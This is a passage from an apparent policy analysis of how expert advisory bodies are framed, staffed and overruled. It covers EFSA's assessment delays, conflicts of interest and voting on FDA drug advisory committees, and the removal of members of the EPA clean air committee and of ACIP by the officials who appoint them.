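El Gemayel went further and argued that economic and political considerations in risk management often reflect an imbalance of power that favours major industry and political stakeholders at the expense of nutrition and health. El Gemayel proposed separating these considerations from risk managers' decisions. That would be hard under a law that requires managers to take other legitimate factors into account. The SAFE FOODS project's idea of recording such considerations in a public evaluation report seems more workable.

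It is harder to establish how often industry gets the decisions it wants. El Gemayel, who reviewed the law and the literature, acknowledges that industry's involvement in decision-making "remains poorly substantiated". Bengtsson found that strict EU law continued to hold back the market for GM products, despite the industry's interest in expanding it. Companies evidently can influence how a question is framed, but these two works do not show that they control the decisions.

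### The dispute over EFSA's speed

Twenty-four industry organisations, representing businesses from pesticide makers to pet food producers, complained in FEFANA's *Open Letter of Business and Agri-Food Industry stakeholders* (28 May 2025) that EFSA's assessments were slow and unpredictable, which put companies off the EU market. They objected to a growing number of requests for extra data, to guidance that changed during an assessment, and to the paperwork that the Transparency Regulation had added.

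The letter's signatories also asked for more influence for industry. They wanted its experts closely involved at every stage of writing guidance, and they wanted EFSA to admit scientists with some industry-funded work to its panels, provided they had no conflict of interest. Such scientists might know more about how factories and farms operate, but they would also be assessing products from the industry that funds some of their research. The signatories did not explain what would count as a conflict of interest.

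One complaint involves a trade-off between capture and delay. EFSA staff who advise a company before it applies generally may not assess its application. This rule stops them from judging an application they helped to shape, but the signatories said it also left the advice too general to be of much use. They wanted something closer to the case-specific advice the European Medicines Agency gives drug companies.

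EFSA accepted part of the argument. According to FoodNavigator's *EFSA wants to get ‘faster and smarter’* (2025), it acknowledged "growing challenges" in delivering assessments on time and said that some improvements, such as earlier and more meaningful contact with applicants, would need changes to the law. Industry kept pressing and took the matter to the Commission in November, in Euroseeds' *Industry letter to EC on urgent action for efficient risk assessment* (2025).

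At EFSA's forum that month, the consumer organisation BEUC attributed many delays to poor applications and said that advising applicants should not take staff away from assessment. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, blamed gaps in companies' data. A Commission official pointed to staff shortages at EFSA and in the member states. In EFSA's report of the panel discussion, no one blamed stakeholder consultation.

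### Waiting for data

EFSA can be slow even when it meets its deadlines. It finished 89% of its assessments on time in 2025, against a target of 94%, according to *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025*, a presentation by EFSA's executive director (Kriz, 2026). Yet a selection of the products that need approval took an average of 767 days by a preliminary count, down from 815 the year before. The legal clock stops while EFSA waits for an applicant to send more data, so those days do not count as late.

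Jerome Le Bloch and colleagues at the consultancy FoodChain ID examined 292 applications for novel foods, such as new protein sources, in *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation*. EFSA has nine months to assess a novel food. According to NutraIngredients' *Long delays in novel food approvals put Europe at risk* (2025), the initial check of an application alone took ten months on average, and the scientific assessment took between six months and four and a half years. Applicants took an average of 130 days to reply to each data request, and waiting for these replies accounted for 47% of the assessment time.

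EFSA said it had no control over how quickly or how well applicants replied, while Le Bloch said EFSA's experts had too much discretion over what to ask for and proposed an oversight panel to review their requests. The panel would in effect be another committee meant to reduce delay. It might stop some unnecessary requests, but it would need time to consider each one, and companies would have a strong incentive to contest the requests that worried them most.

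EFSA has published a partial breakdown of why its experts ask for more data. *Increased Efficiency in Risk Assessment* (Papatryfon, 2025), presented to the Stakeholder Bureau, attributes 35% of requests to applicants leaving out data that the guidance explicitly required. Another 9% were made for technical reasons, 8% because the data were of poor quality, and 8% because the experts wanted something that the guidance did not mention or left ambiguous. These causes cover only 60% of the requests, and EFSA classified them itself.

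Better framing could most obviously prevent the last group. For instance, an Interface Committee could have settled in advance whether a novel protein needed a particular allergy test, but it could not have made a company submit a test that the guidance already required. If the breakdown is roughly right, the framing stage would have saved some time on data requests, but less than König hoped when suggesting that the new routines might eventually offset the resources they required.

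Clearer guidance may help more. In *Update on Speed of Risk Assessment*, de Sèze and Vagenende (2026) told EFSA's board that the clock stopped less often and assessments went faster after EFSA updated its guidance on food enzymes in 2022. The update simplified the requirements and involved stakeholders. Other changes may have contributed, since this only compares results before and after the update, but it suggests that consulting people once, on guidance that applies to many applications, can save time later.

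### Too few assessors

Pesticides have a different problem. EFSA completed only 69% of its pesticide assessments on time in 2025, and the biggest obstacle arises before its review begins. When a company wants to renew the approval of a pesticide ingredient, a national authority drafts the assessment, and EFSA and the other member states then review it. In *Omnibus X*, a May 2026 letter to the French member of parliament Benoît Biteau, Kriz (2026) explained that the national authorities lacked the staff to produce good drafts on time. About 80 overdue renewals had reached the review, and another 120 were still with the national authorities.

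Kriz estimated that clearing all 200 would take eight years with existing resources, or three years with 50 more staff and €15 million. Finishing in eight years would require 25 renewals a year, but EFSA closed only 11 questions on renewals in 2025, so even the eight-year estimate may be optimistic.

The delay favours the companies, because a pesticide already on sale usually stays on the market in the meantime. Biteau wrote that a committee of member state representatives systematically extended approvals when a renewal was running late, although EU courts had ruled that extensions must be exceptional. Biteau also said that the Commission was proposing approvals without a time limit for some substances, partly to reduce the backlog. If so, the Commission was responding to a shortage of assessors by proposing to assess some substances less often.

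### How much time consultation takes

Consultation appears to account for a small part of the total time. For the environmental guidance on GM animals, EFSA took comments from June to the end of August 2012 and published the final version in May 2013. Even if that whole period were due to consultation, it would be about 11 months of the six years since the Commission's request. In their 2026 presentation on speed, de Sèze and Vagenende focused on the wait for information from applicants and did not list consultation among the causes of delay.

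This does little to help the case for the Interface Committee, which would have met before and after each assessment it handled. EFSA closed 610 questions in 2025. Two meetings on each would have meant more than 1,200 meetings a year for 20 people, most of whom had other jobs. The committee could have worked only if officials had sent it a small fraction of the questions.

The Commission had until 28 March 2026 to complete a review of EFSA's performance. *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (Food Safety News, 2025) reported that 59 of the 188 responses to the public consultation came from industry and 48 from public authorities. EFSA's *Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026) still described the review as due to be finalised in 2026, and the review was not on the agenda for the board's June 2026 meeting.

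EFSA has meanwhile gone ahead with its own plan. Its *Update on speed of risk assessment* (2026) lists the main elements as better applications, a leaner process, more capacity and shorter outputs. In December 2025, the board adopted new targets for total assessment time. The targets for 2029 assume that EFSA will be able to give applicants scientific advice in advance, that the law will become simpler and that resources will increase, none of which EFSA can decide alone. In the first four months of 2026, EFSA was about as punctual with products that need approval as it was the year before, according to its *P1 progress report* (2026).

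## US drug advisory committees: financial ties, votes and final decisions

The Interface Committee was never set up, but the United States has for decades asked standing committees of outsiders to judge individual drugs in public. These committees advise the FDA, which both assesses drugs and decides whether companies may sell them. They therefore bring the agency's staff together with outside scientists, patients and consumers, rather than connecting two organisations as the Interface Committee would have. Members have to disclose their financial ties and vote on the record, so researchers can test for capture by comparing members' ties with their votes.

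### How a meeting works

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, each for a field such as cancer drugs or medical devices. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, describes the two that review opioid painkillers. Each has 11 regular voting members, one of whom represents consumers, and may have an industry member who cannot vote. The FDA can add temporary voting members who know the disease under discussion, and nearly always includes a patient or carer. Regular members serve for up to four years. The FDA usually appoints them after a public call for nominations, but the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can also pick them directly and remove them early.

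Suppose a company wants to sell a new cancer drug. It presents its trial results to the advisory committee, and FDA reviewers present their own analysis. The members question both sides and listen to speakers from the public, some of whom travel at the company's expense. They then vote on the FDA's question, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and explain their votes. The FDA decides later and doesn't have to follow the advice.

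The FDA does most of the framing because it writes the questions that the committees discuss. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed all 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. At 82 of them, members discussed matters such as how companies should design their trials, and did not vote on any regulatory action. These meetings came closest to a framing stage, and their number fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021. The committees now work almost entirely at the evaluation stage, when it is too late to ask for a different trial.

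A yes-or-no vote can also hide a lot of doubt. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said in 2023 that people should pay less attention to the votes. CSPI (2024), a consumer group, replied that voting helps hold the FDA accountable and makes the committee face the same choice as the agency. In a 2024 survey of current and former members, 95% of respondents wanted a vote on benefits and risks whenever a company seeks approval, according to Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. The firm that ran the survey prepares companies for these meetings, though it is not obvious that companies gain from a vote.

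### Financial ties and votes

Federal law bars committee members from meetings that could affect their own finances, unless the FDA grants a waiver. The FDA may grant one if it judges that its need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict of interest, or that the financial interest is too small to matter.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied how members with financial ties voted. They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA to get more disclosure. They used the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant had declared a conflict. The FDA excluded only 1% of committee members.

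Seventy-six meetings had a usable vote on a particular product. Lurie and colleagues compared people with and without ties at the same meeting, so they left out unanimous votes and meetings where nobody had a tie. Across the 23 remaining meetings, people with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). People with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20% more likely to vote for it. People with ties to the maker itself seemed less likely to vote for its drug, but that comparison included only 11 meetings, too few to establish even the direction of the effect.

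Excluding everyone with a financial tie would not have reversed any vote in the sample, though it would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which was outside the sample, excluding people who had received consulting fees from the makers would have led the committee to recommend taking two of the drugs off the market. Those people cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among people without conflicts.

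*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial interests only in the company that made the drug (the sponsor) had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it as members with no ties. If members with no ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, those with interests only in the sponsor would have a chance of about 60%. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds, which would mean a chance of about 83% on the same assumption. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

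Other studies do not all agree. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* notes that a 2009 study commissioned by the FDA found no statistically significant relationship between ties and votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that members with conflicts had a weak tendency to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a significant tendency to vote against it under a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than either measure. Together, the studies give good reason to worry about close ties to the sponsor, but little reason to assume that any member who receives industry money will vote in industry's favor.

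### One tie or several

Pham-Kanter suggested to Relias Media that people with several ties may depend less on any one company. A researcher paid by five drug makers risks only part of that income by displeasing one of them. People with several ties may also differ from others to begin with, perhaps by being more expert or more sceptical.

The second possibility makes it hard to tell whether payments change votes. A company has good reason to recruit advisers who already think its drug is promising. A cardiologist who has long argued that a type of drug should prevent heart attacks might join the advisory board of a company that makes one, and later vote for it without having changed her mind. The findings on competitor ties in Lurie's study also fit badly with the idea that payments buy votes, since a member who was paid by a competitor and voting for money should want the drug under review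 to fail. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any tie might indicate a generally favourable attitude to industry, and that the FDA's screening might have removed the people with the strongest ties to the sponsor.

A committee full of people who sincerely like a company's drug leans the same way as one full of people the company has paid, so the cause matters less for the committee's advice than for a member's reputation. The cause does affect which remedy would work. Banning payments would help if money changes minds, while balancing the membership would help if companies pay people who already favor their drugs. Counting ties would not address either problem very well, and Pham-Kanter warned that a doctor with one suspicious tie could collect several more to look independent.

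Patient and consumer members can have less visible ties to industry through the groups they belong to. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026; Kanter is the same researcher as Pham-Kanter) examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. The study shows that reserving seats for patients and consumers doesn't guarantee a counterweight to industry, though it did not measure whether representatives with these ties voted differently.

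### What the FDA loses by excluding people

The doctors who know a disease best have often worked on trials of drugs for it, and companies pay for many of those trials. Lurie and colleagues mention that no cardiologist attended a meeting on the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The problem is worse for rare diseases. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* asks whether the FDA should exclude a trial investigator who is one of the world's few experts on a disease.

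Congress capped the number of waivers for advisers with financial conflicts in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. Lurie and colleagues thought the FDA could find enough people without conflicts if it tried, because seven of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. That argument is less convincing for rare diseases with only a handful of specialists.

GAO's figures suggest that the FDA now loses few people at the last stage of screening. The FDA issued 496 invitations to the 17 meetings of its opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025. Members withdrew or had to stay away 15 times, and one received a financial waiver for shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms. These figures leave out experts whom the FDA never invited because it expected a conflict, so the total loss could be larger.

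A possible compromise is to exclude people who own shares in the sponsor or sit on its advisory board, and to be less strict with those who do research for several companies. This would follow Pham-Kanter's results fairly closely. The FDA can also invite an expert with a conflict of interest as a guest speaker, who discloses the interest and presents the science but doesn't vote. The committee would still benefit from the expert's knowledge, although a persuasive speaker might sway more than one member's vote.

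Outsiders cannot easily judge how the FDA makes these choices. In 2019 the agency withdrew its published method for assessing committee members' financial conflicts. By March 2026 it had not replaced it, although a law had required new guidance for more than 13 years.

### How often the FDA departs from the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then did. Unlike the study by Daval and colleagues, it included medical devices. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee.

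In these disagreements, the FDA seems to favor the status quo rather than strictness. According to Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, 48 of the 62 more restrictive decisions kept a new product off the market, at least for a time. But 12 of the 21 less restrictive ones concerned products already on sale, where the committee wanted a measure such as a new warning and the FDA had not acted within a year. This fits Huber's distinction, since inaction hurts a company waiting for approval but benefits one whose product is already on sale.

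Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions agreed with 88% of committee votes, but that the FDA was usually more lenient than the committee when they disagreed. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because whether the FDA appears more lenient or stricter depends on how long after the vote its decisions are counted. The table shows how many new drugs the FDA had approved at two points in time. The later column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug.

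| Committee's vote | Approved one year after the vote | Approved by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

After one year, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 22 of the 30 disagreements, almost the same proportion as in Zhang's study. By November 2022, it was more lenient in 20 of 25. Many of the late approvals came years after the vote, when the company may have had better evidence, so it would be wrong to count them all as overruling the committee. The FDA asked the committee again about only eight drugs, and the committee switched from no to yes on six.

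In other cases, the FDA came closer to overriding the committee. The committee voted to delay approval of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until further trial results came in, but the FDA approved both before it had them. RAPS reports that Daval and colleagues later asked the agency to commit to explaining publicly why it rejects its advisers' recommendations.

High agreement between committee votes and FDA decisions does not prove that committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advice may persuade the FDA, that members may correctly guess what the agency was going to do anyway, or that the agency may organise a meeting to favour the answer it wants. In the last case, officials would have captured the committee. Recording the reviewers' provisional view before each meeting and checking how often it changed afterwards could help separate these explanations.

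### Aducanumab

The best-known override concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. After analysing more data, the company concluded that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other.

On 6 November 2020, the FDA asked its committee on nervous system drugs whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA still approved the drug on 7 June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked the committee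 to vote on whether to approve the drug on that basis.

Three members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, which may be relevant to its criticism of how the FDA uses its committees. Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated and reported in December 2022 that the FDA's dealings with Biogen had been unusually close and poorly documented. FDA staff had also worked with Biogen on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee.

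The committee rejected Biogen's case almost unanimously, so the company evidently had not captured it. This was despite the nervous system committee having the highest rate of consumer members tied to industry-funded groups in Kanter and Mankowitz's study, at 89% of meetings. Biogen's influence came through contact with the agency before the members met. The committee could not prevent the approval, but its vote made the disagreement public, and without that vote the investigators would have had less to explain.

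### Fewer meetings in 2025 and 2026

The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. In April 2025, under President Trump's second administration, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced limits on company employees serving as committee members. Industry members already had no vote, so the limits changed less than they appeared to.

In September George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency would like to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he said, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He called the meetings redundant and a lot of work for both the company and the FDA. Califf, by then a former commissioner, found this reasoning hard to follow and said outside views are extremely useful to FDA staff before they make a final decision, according to Becker's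 Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*. After the KFF report appeared, Tidmarsh retreated and said the FDA would decide case by case, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*. The FDA held no meeting on a drug application between July 2025 and the end of April 2026.

Before the meetings resumed, a senior official complained to reporters that they were costly and slow, that companies arranged for favourable speakers, and that some members didn't read the material. Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought* (2026) quotes the official as saying that they "often use oomph and flash instead of scientific truth". The evidence on paid travel and patient groups partly supports the complaint about speakers, but this seems a better reason to change who speaks than to hold no public meeting.

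By then the FDA had begun publishing its letters rejecting drugs, which show the public some of the agency's reasoning. But the letters come after the decision, and they give outsiders no chance to question the company or the reviewers.

Makary meanwhile used panels of invited experts. Twelve people he had chosen recommended removing prominent warnings from hormone treatments for menopause, and in November 2025 health officials announced that they would do so. In *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, Zuckerman (2025) criticised these panels for lacking a range of opinion and a robust review of the evidence, and quoted Makary's view that the traditional committees are "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive". FDA officials told GAO that the panels are not covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership. The panels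 may be quicker and cheaper, but they make it much easier for an official to choose members who will give the answer the official wants.

The FDA went against the committee's vote after three of seven meetings in 2025 (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies (BioSpace, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). With only seven meetings, one different decision would have moved the 2025 rate by 14 percentage points, so the increase is weak evidence that the FDA's attitude changed.

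The first meeting after the gap, on 30 April 2026, considered two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. The committee voted 7–1 for one and 6–3 against the other, camizestrant, a pill for advanced breast cancer. In the camizestrant trial, doctors changed patients' treatment when a blood test found a mutation, instead of waiting for the cancer to grow. Members wanted proof that switching early helped patients live longer, but the trial was too small to provide it. In McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, said that a broader discussion of the trial design would have been more useful. That discussion could have taken place at a framing meeting before the trial, when AstraZeneca could still have changed the design.

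The FDA approved camizestrant in September despite the vote. By then its committees were meeting more often. In July, one panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The result suited the agenda of health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

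On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new committee members and called the committees a cornerstone of its work. This differs sharply from Tidmarsh's position a year earlier. The FDA's support may not last, because the agency has changed leaders repeatedly, most recently in December, when Sara Brenner returned as acting commissioner.

### Whether meetings lengthen reviews

The officials who called the meetings slow did not say how much time the meetings add. A meeting takes months to prepare, but the FDA can do much of that work while its reviewers are still assessing the drug. The FDA also agrees to a target date for each decision in return for companies' fees. If it holds a meeting and still decides by that date, the committee has not made the decision late.

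Daval and colleagues found that, among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a vote in favour and 700 days after a vote against. This difference is a poor measure of delay caused by the committee, because drugs that fail to convince the members usually have weaker evidence, and the FDA might have asked for more evidence anyway.

It is unclear whether the committee delayed the FDA's decision on camizestrant. After the vote, the FDA postponed the decision so that it could review further analyses it had requested from AstraZeneca, and it approved the drug about four months after the meeting. The committee's objections may have prompted the request, but the FDA had doubts about the trial before the meeting. Reviews can apparently also run late without a committee's involvement. Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca's breast cancer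 drug after negative adcomm vote* reports that the agency extended its reviews of drugs from Biogen, Savara and Travere after those companies sent in more information, and that it blamed another delay on a heavy workload and limited resources.

Comparing review times for drugs with and without a meeting would not show whether meetings slow reviews either, because the FDA tends to send its advisers the harder cases. A fair comparison would need drugs with similarly disputed evidence, only some of which went to a committee. A few such drugs may have missed committee review during the nine months without drug meetings.

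## US air quality and vaccine committees: members replaced by the officials who appoint them

An official who dislikes a committee's advice can reject it, as the FDA sometimes does, or replace the committee's members. Administrations of both US parties have replaced the whole Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on air pollution limits. In June 2025 health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed everyone on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Congress has given both committees a legal role, so officials can't easily do without them, and the disputes have mostly been about who sits on them.

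### How the EPA reviews an air pollution limit

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits for common pollutants such as ozone, lead and fine particles, and to review each limit every five years. It also requires the agency's head, the administrator, to appoint seven people to advise on the reviews. They must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. For large reviews the EPA has usually added a panel of specialists, because seven people can't cover everything from lung disease to atmospheric chemistry.

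The review of fine particles that ended in December 2020 followed the usual steps. These particles are at most 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The limit at the time was an annual average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air, with a separate limit of 35 for a single day. EPA staff first wrote a plan setting out the review's questions, and the committee commented on it, which amounts to a framing stage. The staff then compiled a science assessment of how strongly the evidence links particles to death and various illnesses. They followed it with a policy assessment of whether that evidence calls the existing limits into question and what alternatives it would support. The committee discussed drafts of both documents in public and wrote to the administrator, who proposed a decision, took comments and issued the final rule.

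The policy assessment links risk assessment to risk management. It usually leaves the administrator some choice over the margin of safety. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets air quality limits, so the administrator can't weigh the committee's advice against the cost of following it.

The Act also requires the administrator to explain any important departure from the committee's advice. In 2006 the EPA kept an annual particle limit of 15, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the limit back in 2009 because the agency had not adequately explained why it was strict enough to protect health. An administrator who expects unwelcome advice therefore has a reason to change the committee before it reports.

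### The grant-holders and the particle panel

On 31 October 2017, EPA administrator Scott Pruitt barred scientists who held EPA grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He argued that people who depend on an agency for money may not be independent of it. Critics replied that ethics rules already kept advisers out of matters affecting their own grants, and that the bar excluded university researchers while leaving people paid by industry eligible. The bar exempted state, local and tribal agencies that received EPA grants, which is hard to reconcile with Pruitt's argument.

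Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, cut the committee's expert support. In October 2018 he filled five of the seven seats and disbanded the panel of specialists who were due to help with the particle review. The EPA wanted to finish the review by the end of 2020 and said the seven-member committee, which is all the Act requires, could do the work. But in April 2019 the members told Wheeler that they lacked some of the necessary expertise, and asked for the old panel or one like it. Wheeler instead gave them about a dozen consultants, who answered written questions but did not deliberate with them.

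The disbanded panel met anyway in October 2019, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that was suing the EPA over the grant-holder bar. It concluded that the existing limits did not protect public health and recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10 and a daily limit of 25 to 30. Two months later the official committee agreed to leave the daily limit at 35 but split over the annual one, which some members saw no good reason to change.

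Much of the disagreement was about causation. Tony Cox, a risk analyst who chaired the official committee, thought many studies showed that deaths were higher where pollution was higher, but not that cutting pollution would prevent deaths. The panel thought consistent results from many populations, backed by laboratory work, were enough. Scientists can honestly disagree about this, so the official committee's position does not prove capture. But Wheeler had chosen the official committee's members and removed the specialists best placed to argue back. The panel was not neutral either, because the EPA had picked its members under the previous administration and its host was a party to the dispute.

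In December 2020 the EPA kept both limits, although its own staff had concluded that the evidence could support a lower annual one. After the change of government, the agency reopened the decision with a new committee and a new particle panel. In 2022 most of the committee's members favoured an annual limit of 8 to 10 and the rest favoured 10 to 11. The EPA chose 9 in February 2024. The disbanded panel had already recommended 8 to 10 from older studies, so the change of advisers probably mattered more than the newer studies available by then.

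In November 2025, during Donald Trump's second term, the EPA asked the appeals court in Washington to strike down the 2024 limit. It argued that the agency's previous leaders had not carried out the full review that the Act requires.

### Court rulings on the grant-holder bar

Opponents of Pruitt's bar won in three courts in 2020. A federal judge in New York struck it down because the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation. The appeals court in Washington also found it arbitrary, since the agency had ignored the government's existing view that ethics rules could deal with grants. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, the appeals court in Boston allowed a challenge under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. It held that judges can enforce the Act's fair balance requirement, a ruling that became important in the vaccine case six years later.

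The EPA then lifted the ban, but the official committee had already given its advice on particles. The rulings did not restore the particle panel, which Wheeler could disband because the Clean Air Act requires only the seven-member committee.

### The resets of 2021 and 2025

In March 2021 EPA administrator Michael Regan dismissed every member of the clean air committee and of the Science Advisory Board, which advises the agency on a wider range of science. He cited the bar on grant holders and the loss of the pollution panels as reasons. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* called the dismissals unusual and reported that two of the seven new committee members were returning Trump appointees. The American Thoracic Society, a society of lung specialists, said in *EPA Dismisses Trump Appointed Members* (2021) that it would recommend several of its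 members for seats.

Cox and another dismissed adviser, Stanley Young, sued, arguing that a committee without anyone from industry was unbalanced. In February 2022 a federal judge refused to stop the new committee's work. The law on fair balance therefore did not give a regulated industry a seat simply because the limits would affect it.

On 28 January 2025, eight days into Trump's second term, acting administrator James Payne again removed every member of both bodies. Reilly (2025), in *EPA fires science advisers*, noted the similarity to what the Biden administration had done. In an email seen by NPR (2025), Payne told members that the agency was "resetting" the two bodies. In March, the EPA called for nominations and said it wanted to reverse the bodies' politicisation under Biden. The new administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised an independent group of advisers.

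The dismissed chairs disputed that the committees had been politicised, according to Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?* The campaign group Earthjustice called the dismissals a purge and said the EPA had given no justification. Internal emails support part of that complaint. *'Do what y'all need to do'* (Reilly, 2025) found that senior appointees had put almost no explanation in writing, and that one approved the plan by email about an hour before the agency began telling members.

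Regan gave fuller reasons, and a court had already rejected one of the policies he was reversing. But both administrators used the same power to end terms early, which the Clean Air Act does not restrict. The Act protects the committee's existence and its advice more strongly than it protects the members. A scientist who joins the committee now has to expect that a change of president may end the appointment before the stated term is over.

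### Reviews that miss the five-year deadline

Wheeler based his case for disbanding the particle panel on speed, and the EPA's record makes delay a fair concern. The agency set its first particle limits in 1971. Congress added the five-year rule in 1977 and wanted the first round of reviews finished by the end of 1980.

| EPA decision on particle limits | Approximate time since the previous decision |
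|---|---|
| July 1987 | 16 years |
| July 1997 | 10 years |
| September 2006 | 9 years |
| December 2012 | 6 years |
| December 2020 | 8 years |
| February 2024 | 3 years |

The last decision came quickly because the EPA was reconsidering its previous one and reused much of the assessment. Other pollutants have gone longer between reviews. The EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not complete another review until 2008. Missing the deadline has no automatic consequence, so somebody has to sue to enforce it. The EPA made its 1997 and 2012 particle decisions under court-ordered deadlines.

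The specialist panel cannot have caused most of the eight-year wait before the 2020 decision. Almost six of those years had passed by October 2018, when the EPA released the first draft of the science assessment for the committee to review. The agency would have saved more time by writing that draft sooner than by going without the panel. The best evidence for Wheeler's approach is the ozone review, which also went ahead without a specialist panel. It ended in December 2020, just over five years after the previous decision, but the EPA gave up much of the expert scrutiny to finish that quickly.

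As in Huber's account of standard setting, a late review helps the companies that would have to pay for a stricter limit. A rushed review can help them too if it leaves the limit unchanged.

### How ACIP gets from evidence to a recommendation

ACIP has advised on vaccines since 1964, and much of its work takes place before its public meetings. Work groups study the research on a vaccine's safety and effectiveness and draft a recommendation. The full committee then discusses the findings and votes in public, and the CDC director adopts, changes or rejects the recommendation. *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), a court filing for the Trump administration, describes these steps and reproduces the judge's order under appeal.

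Medical societies have long sent liaison representatives to ACIP, who have sat on work groups and helped to review the clinical evidence. ACIP therefore mixes outside experts, officials and interested groups much as the Interface Committee would have done, except that ACIP's interested groups cannot vote.

ACIP uses its Evidence to Recommendations framework to turn findings into advice. Members consider how serious the disease is, how a vaccine's benefits compare with its harms, and what patients value. They also weigh cost, fairness, practicality and whether people will accept the vaccine. For example, they considered whether to extend vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer, to adults aged 27 to 45. The benefit varied a lot from person to person, a routine programme would have been expensive, and it was unclear how big the problem was at that age.

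ACIP chose "shared clinical decision-making" for this group, meaning the doctor and patient decide case by case. Under a routine recommendation, doctors vaccinate by default unless there is a medical reason not to. The framework records such value judgements next to the evidence, which is roughly what the SAFE FOODS project wanted its evaluation report to do.

ACIP's advice has unusual legal force. Once the CDC director adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine at no charge. Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and the veterans' health system also follow ACIP's recommendations. So does Vaccines for Children, which buys vaccines for children whose families might not be able to afford them.

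### Why Kennedy dismissed the members

Kennedy removed all 17 members on 9 June 2025 and named the first replacements two days later. He said that conflicts of interest had turned the committee into a rubber stamp for vaccines and that a new one would restore public trust. The health department added that the Biden administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in 2024, so without removals the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

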